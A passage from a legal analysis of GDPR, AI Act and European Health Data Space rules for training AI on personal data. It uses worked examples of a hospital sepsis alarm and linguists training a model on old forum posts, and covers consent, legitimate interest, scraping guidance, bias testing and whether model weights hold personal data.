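Researchers often can't describe every future study when they collect data, so they may ask for broad consent, in which people agree to the use of their data in an area of research. The area can be a field, such as oncology, or an expected result, such as better treatments from genetic research. An area described only as "scientific research" is too vague.

"Research with artificial intelligence" would probably also be too vague, because it names a method that could be used to study anything from tumours to advertising. "Research into detecting infections earlier, including with AI" gives patients a much better idea of what they are agreeing to. Their consent would not cover a company that later uses the records to tune a commercial product.

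The EDPB expects extra safeguards to make up for the missing detail, above all ongoing information about each new project. Its example is a network of university hospitals that shares coded patient records for research in listed medical disciplines. An independent ethics committee approves each project, and the network describes it on a website and in a newsletter. A patient's consent covers data from five years of treatment. After that, the hospitals must ask again before adding new data, but may keep using the older data for a further fixed period.

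Dynamic consent means asking people again for each project, or each stage of one, once its purpose is known. It suits teams in regular contact with their participants, such as researchers who record the same volunteers' speech every year. It works badly for a hospital archive, because many former patients have moved or won't answer. A team can also obtain broad consent at the start and ask people again only when a project goes beyond what they agreed to or could reasonably expect.

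### A task in the public interest

Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest. EU or national law must provide the basis for the task, but it doesn't have to describe each study. It can instead authorise an organisation to do research in a certain field. The EDPB's examples of suitable national laws include the Finnish Data Protection Act and Sweden's law on higher education.

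Performing a task in the public interest is often the natural legal ground for a public university. If national law makes research one of its tasks, its linguists don't need each author's consent to train a model on a collection of letters. They must still show that the processing is necessary and proportionate, and the law must be clear enough for people to foresee how it applies.

Private organisations can use this ground too, if the law covers what they do. A private institute that runs a cancer register under a statute is a likely example. A company can't use it just because it believes its model will benefit the public. A task under the law of a country outside the European Economic Area doesn't count either, so an American state university that collects data about Europeans would need another legal ground.

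The ground also applies only to processing for the task. A law that requires a university to do research and teach hardly covers a spin-off company that trains a customer service bot on the same letters.

### Legitimate interest

Most private developers rely on legitimate interest, the ground in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. It has three conditions. The controller or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

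Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks. Other research bodies can use this ground more easily than ordinary businesses can. The European Data Protection Board accepts both commercial and non-profit research as a legitimate interest, and says that controllers can often give this interest significant weight in the balancing test because genuine research benefits society.

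Suppose linguists at a private university want to study how informal Dutch has changed since 2005. They plan to train a small language model that can write in the style of any given year. Ten forums on hobbies such as gardening and cycling hold 40 million posts by 200,000 people.

Consent is not realistic here. If the team could still reach 60% of the authors and a third of those agreed, it would have posts from 40,000 people, or 20% of the total. Most would probably be recent users, so the sample would be weakest for the early years that the study needs most.

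#### Is the interest legitimate?

A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly described, and real rather than speculative. "Improving AI" would be too vague, but "measuring changes in informal written Dutch between 2005 and 2025, and publishing the results" is easily specific enough. For a general-purpose model whose later uses are undecided, the EDPB recommends stating the objective of development, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific.

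#### Is the processing necessary?

The team has to consider whether the data will serve the purpose and whether a less intrusive method would work equally well. Newspaper articles would be less intrusive, but journalists don't write about tomatoes the way people chat about them. Synthetic posts would also be a poor substitute, since they would mainly reflect what the program that generated them had already learned.

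The amount of data is harder to justify. By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so a model with 100 million parameters needs about 2 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per post, the forums hold 4 billion tokens, so half the posts would be enough.

A team could get around this limit by choosing a model twice as large, so it also has to justify the model's size. It can do this, for example, by training smaller versions first and stopping when a larger one no longer measures language change better. The team doesn't need usernames, e-mail addresses or phone numbers. If the linguists want to know whether individuals change their style, they can replace each username with a code.

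#### Do the users' interests override it?

The university has a strong interest because it is doing research and will publish the findings. Against this, users have an interest in controlling what happens to their words. Some wrote under a pseudonym and could be harmed if a model helped someone identify them. People who expect companies and universities to collect everything they write may also censor themselves.

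Reasonable expectations are the weakest point. A gardener who posted in 2006 could expect strangers to read the post, but not to train a language model on it. The EDPB thinks people who make something visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to reuse it, but not always, and not for every purpose. Hacker thinks people's expectations will rarely support AI training.

The team can compensate for this weakness with safeguards. It can announce the project on the forums a few weeks before it collects the posts, let users opt out without giving a reason, remove duplicate posts so that the model is less likely to memorise them, and let other researchers use the model only under an agreement.

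The EDPB's two drafts treat safeguards a little differently. In the draft on web scraping, the EDPB warns controllers not to confuse extra measures with those the GDPR already requires. In the draft on research, it tells them to take the compulsory safeguards of Article 89 into account in the balancing test. The safest course for the university is to do what the law requires, judge the remaining risk, and then reduce it with voluntary measures such as the early opt-out.

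The team should leave out one forum entirely because its robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs should not visit, excludes the whole site. It should also leave out the members-only section of another forum, where people discuss their debts. With those exclusions, the project probably passes the test. It might fail if the team collected everything, kept the usernames and let anyone download the weights.

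At a public university, the same linguists would normally rely on their public-interest task as the legal ground instead. They would be wise to adopt much the same safeguards, because that ground also requires processing to be necessary and proportionate.

### The draft guidelines on web scraping

The EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026 apply directly to the private university but not to a public one. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* that the EDPB issued a four-page summary for developers during the consultation, which ran until 30 October 2026.

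The guidelines also apply to a developer who hires a firm to scrape data or who reuses a dataset that another organisation has scraped. A developer who hires a firm is usually the controller, and the firm may be only a processor. When a developer reuses a dataset, the developer and the organisation that scraped it are each in principle responsible for their own processing.

The EDPB considers consent an unlikely ground for scraping, because developers have no direct relationship with the people whose data they collect. Putting something online is not consent to scraping, and neither is the absence of a robots.txt file. It recommends measures such as these:

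| Stage | Measures |
|---|---|
| Before collection | Consider artificial data; set precise criteria; work out what personal data the sources contain; leave out sites used mainly by children and sites that block scraping |
| During and after collection | Filter out items with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers; record the date of collection; replace, anonymise or pseudonymise personal data where feasible; delete what is unnecessary |
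| Training | Remove duplicates and take other steps against memorisation |
| Contact with the public | Publish an up-to-date list of scraped sites; let people opt out, if possible before collection |

These measures can change the result, as two examples show. A company that gathers public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, without protecting the data or limiting misuse, can't rely on legitimate interest. A company that builds a text generator can generally pass the balancing test if it uses only freely accessible material that people have clearly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights.

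Few real datasets fit the second example, because people constantly write about others. A gardener who complains online about a neighbour's hedge can't make the neighbour's data public on the neighbour's behalf. The linguists have the same problem. They could use software that replaces names with placeholders, though it would miss some.

The weight the EDPB gives to robots.txt files is also open to question. A website's owner writes the file, often for commercial reasons, and may block scrapers to sell the same posts to an AI company. The file is therefore better evidence of what the owner wants than of what users want. A block still matters for the balance if users know about it, because they can then reasonably expect their posts to stay out of training data.

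### Criticism from both sides

In comments dated 30 October 2026, EPIC, an American privacy organisation, urged the EDPB to state more firmly when developers can't lawfully scrape data for AI training, "which is nearly always". It also objected that the draft leaves out data brokers who collect large datasets without planning to train AI themselves. These brokers would not follow the advice on choosing sources and assessing risks before collection, even though AI developers may buy their datasets.

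The objection about brokers is convincing. A developer who buys a finished dataset can filter it, but can't undo the collection or offer people an opt-out before it. The GDPR applies to brokers whether or not these guidelines mention them, but practical advice would help the authorities enforce it. EPIC's broader claim is harder to reconcile with the GDPR, which doesn't specifically ban scraping and requires a separate assessment of each case, and the linguists' project is a good example of why the answer can vary.

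Commercial lawyers criticise the draft for different reasons. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting that controllers may not know what they have collected, that models can't easily unlearn data, and that some questions belong partly to other authorities, but criticises it for not always adjusting its requirements to these limits. For example, a developer who can't tell whose data are in a dataset of billions of pages must still be able to demonstrate compliance for all of it.

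A good answer is that a developer who chooses to collect billions of pages has created this difficulty and could collect fewer. That answer is weaker for a developer who has already narrowed the sources and still can't find every name.

The same commentary, which the National Law Review also published, questions the role of copyright in the text generator example. Data protection authorities have no special competence in copyright. An infringement also harms the author of a text, who may not be the person whose data the text contains. Copyright may help to show whether the developer's interest is lawful, the first condition, but it is little help in assessing the effect on people's privacy.

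### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The best-known judgment on this ground concerns Meta's plan, announced in spring 2025, to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the planned start.

The court applied the same three steps to legitimate interest. It accepted Meta's interest in developing AI as legitimate. It found no less intrusive method that would work as well, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. In the balancing test, it relied on Meta's safeguards. Meta would use only posts that search engines could also find and would remove direct identifiers such as names and e-mail addresses, and it let users object or make their posts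 private.

The second step is open to criticism. A model can need a great deal of text without needing social media posts, let alone those of every adult user who hasn't objected. The court's third step is more persuasive for people with an account, who could act on Meta's announcement. Opting out was much harder for people without an account who appeared in a friend's public post. The court's separate reasoning on sensitive data, which it based on the AI Act, is even weaker.

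The ruling has limited authority because the court decided an urgent application after a summary examination, and its judgment doesn't bind courts in other member states. Hacker calls the ruling much contested and notes that the EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the balancing test for AI training.

It also offers little support to scrapers. Meta was using posts from its own platforms, where it could notify users, but a company that scrapes other people's websites usually can't notify the people whose data it collects. The EDPB's draft on scraping covers only data from outside sources, so it wouldn't apply to Meta's project.

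### Proposed Article 88c

The Commission wants to settle part of this dispute through its GDPR Omnibus proposal, which would add an Article 88c under which developing and operating an AI system or model can be a legitimate interest. The balancing test would still apply, as would any consent requirement in other laws. EAIF (2026), commenting on the proposal, lists the conditions as stronger technical and organisational safeguards, data minimisation and a right to object that the controller can't override.

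The clause was nearly dropped. In April 2026 the member states opposed it, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. It was still missing in June, when Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the Council for moving much of the reform into recitals and EDPB guidance, which lack the force of an article. The Irish presidency then restored the clause. By September a draft had leaked, and the education unions were protesting against it in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). The Council adopted the clause as Article 88bis on 21 October.

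According to Cornelißen's summary, the Council's version allows controllers to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, subject to the usual balancing test. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. This right to object is weaker than the unconditional one in the Commission's version, because a controller can refuse an objection under Article 21 if it has compelling grounds.

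Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The vote covered the whole package, and Germany's known objections concerned other parts of it, such as cookies and trade secrets. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Estonia, Bulgaria and Latvia did oppose the AI clause, while Spain wanted companies to continue justifying any use of real data.

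The main argument for the clause is that it would bring certainty. National authorities and courts could no longer dispute whether AI development can be a legitimate interest, and small developers without large legal departments would benefit from a clear answer. Hacker agrees that the proposals would bring needed certainty, but is concerned about their breadth and safeguards. Agence Europe reported that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the clause in February, provided it came with safeguards.

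The benefit may be small, since the EDPB already accepts that developing AI can be a legitimate interest. When developers fail the legitimate interest test, they mostly fail at the necessity or balancing step, and the clause keeps both. It would have made no difference to the linguists, because no one doubted that their interest was legitimate.

Opponents fear that it would change the balance in practice. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warns of a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. noyb's *AI* (2026) claims that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, which overstates the change because the text keeps the balancing test. noyb is more convincing when it argues that the references to Articles 21 and 24 in the Council's safeguards repeat duties that controllers already have. A judge might also infer from the specific mention of AI that legislators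 wanted the balancing test to favour its developers more often.

Another objection is that the GDPR otherwise applies to every technology alike. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia argued that the AI provisions would undermine this principle. For example, two insurers might use the same customer files to predict who will cancel a policy, one with rules written by its staff and the other with a trained model. Only the second could cite the new clause, though both affect customers' privacy equally. The problem arises mainly because the clause covers "operation" as well as training. A clause limited to training would be easier to defend, because training needs large amounts of data and most ordinary software doesn't. Hacker recommends a similar limit on the proposed exception for sensitive data.

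Parliament has not agreed on any wording, and its two lead negotiators still disagree strongly. According to Ströbele Romero, Marina Kaljurand says there can be no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Until a law passes, developers have to meet the three conditions of Article 6(1)(f) without relying on Article 88c.

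### The legal ground for the sepsis records

The hospital and the company each need a legal ground for their own part of the work. Consent would be a poor choice for both, because many former patients would be hard to reach and those who had been most seriously ill would be the least likely to answer.

If the university hospital is a public body, it can't rely on legitimate interest for its research. It should rely on its public-interest task, after checking that national law makes research part of that task. The company can rely on the same ground only if the law covers private partners. Otherwise it needs legitimate interest, and it has a good case if it trains on coded records under the research plan. Reusing the records to tune the product would require a new balancing test, in which the company's interest would not get the extra weight given to research.

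The AI Act requires the partners to get patients' consent to take part in the ward test, but the partners can keep the same legal grounds for processing the patients' data. The consent form should explain the difference between this consent and those grounds. Because the records concern health, the partners need a second permission in addition to a ground under Article 6 of the GDPR.

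## Health records and other sensitive data

Article 9(1) of the GDPR bans processing data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A controller may process such data only if one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) applies, and it also needs a legal ground under Article 6.

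Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on scientific research, the ban covers files that state a diagnosis, other data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact, and sensitive facts that a controller infers. For example, a list of someone's pharmacy orders is health data, and a program that guesses shoppers' religion from their purchases produces sensitive data.

The hospital collected its patients' records under the exception for medical care, which covers treating patients and running health services but not a study meant to help other people later. Researchers usually have to rely on explicit consent, the exception for data that people have plainly made public themselves, or a law that permits research.

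### Explicit consent and public posts

Consent is explicit if the person clearly states that they agree to this use of their data, for example by signing a statement that says so. Explicit consent can be broad or dynamic. Consent to take part in a study is separate and often does not meet this standard. Researchers can use one form to request consent to both the study and the data use if they keep the two requests clearly apart, though the EDPB thinks that very sensitive projects may need a separate form.

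The exception for public data applies if the person has "manifestly" made the data public. According to the EU's Court of Justice, the person must have intended, by a clear and deliberate act, to let the general public see the data. Politicians who state their views on social media easily meet this test. In a harder example from the EDPB, a private institute studies how social media affects young adults' mental health and wants to use their profile posts on the subject. The institute first checks that the platform keeps profiles private unless users choose otherwise. It then replaces the names with codes, informs the users and lets them object.

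A photograph that a friend posts doesn't count as information the person in it has made public, even if it shows them in a hospital bed. Publishing one sensitive fact also doesn't make other facts of the same kind public, so someone who blogs about having diabetes hasn't made their depression public.

A psychology institute can check one platform's settings, but a developer who scrapes a million websites can't check each one. Even on a single open forum, many posts reveal facts about someone other than the author. The exception therefore suits small, well-defined collections much better than general training data.

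### Research laws

Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary for scientific research, but only on the basis of EU or national law. Researchers sometimes cite it as if it were enough on its own. The EU or national law must be proportionate and must provide specific measures to protect people. A controller has to show that the law covers its project and that it has taken those measures. It may need further measures if the project creates risks the legislators didn't foresee. This could easily happen in machine learning, since a law written for statistical tables may not address the risk that a model memorises records.

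The EDPB lists laws of this kind in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden, among others, but says it hasn't reviewed them. The exceptions for substantial public interest and public health also depend on legislation. Article 9(4) lets member states set extra conditions for genetic, biometric and health data. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) describes years of fragmented national approaches. The draft guidelines can't end this fragmentation because they don't cover how national laws apply.

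### The same study in Denmark and Ireland

Suppose a hospital wants to train the sepsis model on the coded records of 100,000 past patients, 2,000 of whom developed sepsis.

In Denmark, researchers could use patients' sensitive data without asking them. Section 10 of the Danish Data Protection Act allows this if the sole purpose is a scientific or statistical study of significant importance to society and the data are necessary for it. Early detection of a deadly condition should easily meet the importance test. Danish health law separately requires approval before researchers can access patient files.

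In Ireland, the Health Research Regulations of 2018 require explicit consent as a safeguard, even if a hospital relies on a different legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR. The hospital would have to ask the patients for consent or apply to a national committee, which can waive consent if the public interest in the research significantly outweighs the public interest in asking for it. Amendments made in 2021 let a hospital's own staff review existing files without consent in low-risk studies, but a project that gives a company a copy of the records is unlikely to qualify.

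The Irish rule gives patients a say, and the committee can still let a valuable study go ahead. But applying to the committee takes time and may fail, and asking for consent tends to leave out the sickest patients. The Danish rule avoids these problems, but most patients will never learn that they were in the study.

The Danish law does, however, bar researchers from later using the data for anything other than research or statistics. The company could not reuse the records to tune its product, even if that purpose passed the GDPR's compatibility test. Anyone planning a study with a commercial partner should check the national law's rules on later use as well as consent.

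### The European Health Data Space

The European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/327 in February 2025 to set up the European Health Data Space (EHDS), which creates a common procedure for reusing health data and covers patients' access to their own records. Each member state must designate a health data access body, a public authority that decides who may use which data. Hospitals, companies that develop health products and other "health data holders" must then supply the data. Individual researchers and companies with fewer than ten staff are exempt unless national law includes them.

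Anyone can apply, including a company. Article 53 lists the permitted purposes, among them health research that contributes to public health or ensures high quality and safety in care, medicines or devices. This research expressly includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" and developing products and services. A company with a sepsis alarm to sell can therefore be open about its commercial purpose when it applies. The AI Act's exemption for purely scientific work is much narrower, because a commercial purpose rules it out. The algorithm must still serve those health aims and be meant to benefit patients, health professionals or others who use the results, so a program that finds the most profitable patients for a private clinic should not qualify.

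Article 54 of the European Health Data Space Regulation bans using the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, set insurance premiums or loan conditions, screen job applicants, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco. These bans bind the permit holder, but they are less clearly effective against an insurer that later downloads a published model, because the insurer never asked for access to the data.

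#### Permits and secure processing

An applicant must explain what it wants to do, which data it needs, who will see them and why anonymous data wouldn't be enough. It must also show a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, while the EHDS provides the exception to the ban in Article 9. The access body checks the purpose, whether the data are necessary, and the applicant's expertise and safeguards.

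The access body has three months to decide, the hospital has three months to deliver the data, and the body has another two months to make them available, for a total of eight months. If the body extends the first two stages, the total is 14 months, and it can also set a longer time for the last stage.

Member states may also designate "trusted" data holders, which assess applications for their own data. Under this simplified procedure, the holder has two months to assess an application and the access body has another two to decide, a month longer in total than the ordinary deadline. However, the data can then stay with the holder. A university hospital acting as a trusted holder would have a conflict of interest if it had a stake in the applicant's project.

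The people named in the permit work on the records in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system that logs what they do. The permit holder doesn't receive a copy. Records that can't be anonymous are pseudonymised, and only the access body or a trusted third party can hold the key. Users may download only non-personal data, so the company could download its trained weights only if they contained no personal data about the patients.

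A permit lasts for up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once, by up to ten more. The body must delete the data within six months of expiry, but at the user's request it can keep the formula for recreating the dataset. Keeping the formula helps a company that may have to show an assessor years later what it trained on. Users must publish their results in anonymous form within 18 months of finishing. A company that tries to identify patients, takes personal data out of the environment or uses data for a banned purpose can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

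#### Opting out

The EHDS replaces consent with a right to opt out. People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision later. An opt-out applies only to permits issued afterwards, so a project that already has a permit may continue to use the person's data.

Member states can allow certain public bodies, and organisations acting for them, to use the data of people who have opted out. They can do this for important research in the public interest, for example, if no other source would provide the data in time. A company acting on its own behalf can't use this exception.

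Member states may no longer require patients' consent for use under the EHDS. They can keep stricter safeguards only for a few kinds of data, such as genetic data and data from biobanks and wellness apps. The Irish consent rule would therefore not apply to ordinary hospital records that a company obtained through a permit.

An opt-out system keeps the data nearly complete, which matters a great deal for a model that has to work for everybody. But patients who don't opt out often haven't heard of the scheme, so the value of the choice depends on the information they receive. The regulation requires member states to provide an easy way to opt out, and it requires access bodies to publish who has received data and for what purpose. Few patients will look that up, and a leaflet at hospital admission would probably inform more of them.

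#### Start dates

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation in general; deadline for naming access bodies and for the Commission's rules on application forms and secure environments |
| 26 March 2029 | Permits, the duty to supply data and the opt-out, for most data, including patient records and readings from medical devices |
| 26 March 2031 | The same for genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials and investigations, research cohorts, and data on social, environmental and behavioural influences on health |
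| 26 March 2035 | Participation of countries outside the EU |

The EDPB's draft says that controllers can rely on Article 53(1)(e) of the EHDS as an exception to the ban on using health data, but that passage doesn't mention that Article 53 applies only from March 2029. A project that starts in 2027 still has to rely on consent or another law.

### Gathering the sepsis records

The hospital may extract and code the records now if its country has a research law that covers the project and the hospital meets that law's conditions. In a country like Denmark, it can do so without patients' consent, but in one like Ireland, it should apply for a consent waiver before extracting anything. Because the project uses health data on a large scale, the hospital must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to patients and the measures to address those risks.

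Giving the company a copy is harder to justify. The law may cover hospitals but not private partners, and medical confidentiality may prevent the transfer in any case. Both are further reasons for the company's engineers to work on the hospital's servers.

From 26 March 2029, the company could apply for a permit instead. It could use the records but would not receive a copy, patients could opt out, and the company would have to publish its results. The greatest advantage would be that it could request records from rural hospitals in several countries with one application, although each country's access body would decide on its own data. The company needs such records to show under the AI Act that its training data suit rural wards.

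The partners would not have to use this route. The EHDS doesn't affect access under existing kinds of contract, so the hospital could still work with the company under a direct agreement, and national law on consent would continue to apply. Unless the company is a microenterprise, it will also be a health data holder under the EHDS, and from 2031 a competitor could apply for the data from its finished ward test. The access body would have to protect trade secrets and refuse access if it couldn't do so adequately.

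### The AI Act's permission to look for bias

A developer can't tell whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without data on people's ethnic origin, which Article 9 of the GDPR forbids it to use. Article 10(5) of the original 2024 AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The AI Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a wider permission, Article 4a.

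Article 4a sets six conditions, the same as in the 2024 text, and all of them must be met:

| Condition | In the sepsis project |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively | The team tries tests that don't need ethnicity first |
| Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Ethnicity sits in a separate coded file that the main training program can't read |
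| Strict, documented access controls, so that only authorised people bound to confidentiality see the data | Two named statisticians have access |
| No other party receives the data or gains access to them | The hospital tells the company only the results for each group |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The hospital deletes the file and keeps the totals |
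| The GDPR processing records explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data weren't enough | The hospital writes this down before it starts |

The GDPR's other rules still apply.

Article 4a(1) continues the permission for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(2) extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The extension covers only bias that is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits. A city that bought such a tool can now check whether it disadvantages an ethnic minority, even if the tool isn't high-risk. However, only providers of high-risk systems are obliged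 to look for bias.

The Commission's proposal, as published on the parliamentary platform IPEX, presented the extension as a way to make compliance with data protection law easier. The Commission also wanted to lower the threshold from strict necessity to ordinary necessity, but Parliament and Council restored the stricter wording, as Lewis Silkin reports. Recital 9 indicates that the legislators kept the original limits to make sure that the permission satisfied the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, on which it rests. They were also opening the permission to far more users. With a lower threshold, almost any company with a chatbot could have collected data on its customers' religion or sexual orientation and justified this as a fairness check.

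There is a reasonable argument for the lower threshold. A cautious legal department may read "strictly" as a warning and cancel the test, and the people harmed by an unfair system gain nothing from that kind of privacy. But the stricter wording still allows a useful test. It requires the team to try less intrusive methods first and record why they failed, which a careful statistician would want to do anyway.

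### A bias test without recorded ethnicity

Suppose the hospital has never recorded ethnicity, and the team suspects that the alarm misses more cases in one ethnic group, whose members mostly have dark skin. Of the 2,000 patients with sepsis, 200 belong to this group, but nobody knows which ones. The alarm actually catches 70% of their cases and 86% of everyone else's.

The team should begin with the likely cause, the finger-clip oximeters that read too high on dark skin. Laboratory tests of arterial blood don't have this fault, and many ward patients with severe infections will have had both measurements within minutes of each other. The team can therefore check, without any ethnic data, whether the alarm misses more cases where the clip read much higher than the blood test. If it does, the engineers can give the model the blood result where one exists, or make the alarm less dependent on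 the clip.

This method detects only the fault the team thought to look for. Patients who don't share a language with the nurses might report symptoms later, for example, which would affect the records in ways that no blood test shows.

The hospital could then ask the patients, but it would have to write to all surviving sepsis patients, since it doesn't know who belongs to the group. If 20% have died and half of the rest reply, it gets 800 answers, 80 of them from the group. If 56 of those 80 were detected, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 79%. The whole interval is below 86%, so the test could reveal the defect. But the test leaves out patients who died, and they may include the cases that were hardest to detect. The GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data, but asking relatives about a dead patient's origin would often reveal the relatives' own.

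Since the hospital is writing to these patients anyway, it can ask for their explicit consent in the same letter, and then it doesn't need Article 4a for their answers.

Article 4a becomes important if too few people reply and the hospital considers guessing ethnicity from names. The guesses are sensitive data too, so this isn't a way around the ban. They also blur the result. Suppose the software recognises 80% of the group's members but wrongly adds 5% of the other patients:

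| | Sepsis cases | Caught by the alarm | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True members of the group | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All other patients | 1,800 | 1,548 | 86% |
| Labelled as members by the software | 250 | 189 | 76% |
| Labelled as others by the software | 1,750 | 1,499 | 86% |

With guessed labels, the real gap of 16 percentage points shrinks to about 10. The team could miss a smaller gap, so a finding of "no difference" means little unless the team knows how often the software is wrong. It could estimate that error rate from a small sample of patients who have stated their ethnicity.

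The planned ward test can't replace either method. With 22 sepsis cases in six months, it would include about two patients from the group.

If the team uses names, the hospital should keep the names and labels, run the comparison itself and give the company only the totals. Under Article 4a, the company can justify the test as the future provider of a high-risk system, and the hospital can justify it as a future deployer. After deleting the labels, the team would have to produce them again to test a substantially changed model, so it should keep the code and a description of the method.

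### Can exempt research use the permission?

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI made and used solely for scientific research, so it is unclear whether a project under that exemption can still use the permission in Article 4a of the Act. For example, education researchers with their own essay-scoring software might want to know whether it gives lower scores to children from an ethnic minority.

The wording of the Act suggests that researchers whose AI systems are exempt from it can't rely on its exception to the ban on using sensitive data. Article 2(6), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that "this Regulation does not apply" to such systems, and it doesn't preserve any provisions that researchers might find useful. Courts also interpret exceptions to the ban narrowly. It would also be a little inconsistent for researchers to claim that the Act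 doesn't apply to their project while relying on one of its articles.

There are good arguments on the other side. Legislators exempted research to free it from burdens, and are unlikely to have wanted to give a university less room to study discrimination than a company that sells exam software. Recital 9 recognises a substantial public interest in finding bias in AI systems and models of every kind. The conditions in Article 4a would protect the children just as well in a research project, and data protection authorities could supervise the project under the GDPR. Article 2(7) also treats Article 4a as a special rule alongside the GDPR, which makes it easier to see the permission as data protection law that happens to be in the AI Act.

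The wording of Article 2(6) is probably the stronger argument for purely scientific projects, because Recital 9 can't override it. The researchers should rely on a national research law or on explicit consent from those entitled to give it. They face serious difficulty only if their country has no suitable law and they can't ask the families.

The answer should be different for work that is exempt only because nobody has released the system yet. Developers look for bias mostly before release, while they can still correct it. If Article 2(8) removed the permission at that stage, Article 4a would be nearly useless to the providers it names first. Recital 9 also says the permission should be available early, so that providers can prepare for the high-risk duties. The sepsis team trains under Article 2(8), so it can rely on Article 4a.

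### The proposed exception for leftover data

Large collections of text nearly always contain some sensitive data that the developer didn't want. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 Meta judgment that if a controller collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data. Applied literally to machine learning, this rule would make it very hard to train any language model lawfully on web text.

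The private university's linguists, who want to train their model on old forum posts, have this problem. If they use 20 million posts and one in a thousand mentions another person's health, 20,000 posts contain such a mention. A filter that catches 95% of them would still leave 1,000, and the people mentioned in those posts haven't made the information public or consented to its use.

The GDPR Omnibus proposal would add a new Article 9(2)(k) with an exception for developing and operating AI. Under the Commission's text, the controller would first have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still found such data in its datasets or in the model, it would have to remove the data. If removal would take disproportionate effort, for instance because it would mean retraining the model, the controller would have to prevent the data from appearing in the model's output or reaching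 third parties. The linguists could go ahead with their filter, delete any further posts they found, and block the model from repeating what it had learned from those posts.

This is a sensible answer to a problem that no developer can solve completely. It would also reward developers who filter out sensitive posts. Under the literal reading, a developer who removes 95% of them still breaks the law, just like one who removes none.

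The exception's weak point is the phrase "disproportionate effort". The more data a company collects and the more its model costs to train, the easier it is to call removal disproportionate, so the largest scrapers would benefit most. Authorities could prevent this by judging the effort against what the company could reasonably have done before training. The exception covers operating a system as well as developing it. Hacker would limit it to training, which makes sense because a finished system handles far less data at a time and its operator has more control over what goes in.

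The exception would not help the hospital. The team needs patients' health data to predict sepsis, so the data aren't incidental, and the team can't claim that it tried to avoid using them.

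## Personal data inside trained models, and the rights of the people concerned

When training ends, the sepsis partners want to put the model's weights on a public website. The GDPR applies to the weights only if they contain personal data. If they do, any organisation that downloads them needs a legal ground under the GDPR and, because the data concern health, an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data.

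Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. It reasoned that training converts text into tokens and the links between tokens into numbers, so a person's name no longer exists in the weights as a name. When a chatbot states a correct fact about someone, it has calculated a likely sequence of tokens rather than looked up a record. The authority concluded that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, and that people could demand access to or erasure of personal data in a system's inputs and outputs, but not in the model itself.

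The authority was right that a model isn't a database, but what people can get out of a file matters more than how the file stores it. A compressed photograph, like a model, consists only of numbers, yet it is still a picture of somebody if ordinary software can restore it.

### The EDPB's test for models

The EDPB, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), took this second approach when it answered questions from the Irish authority. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so nobody can assume that a model is anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

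- someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the weights
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident

The EDPB requires the likelihood to be "insignificant", not zero. An authority has to consider all the means reasonably likely to be used by the controller or anyone else, including people who obtain the model without permission.

A model designed to give out personal data cannot count as anonymous. One of the European Data Protection Board's examples is a model trained on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice. All other models must be assessed case by case to decide whether they are anonymous. A data protection authority may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anybody can download.

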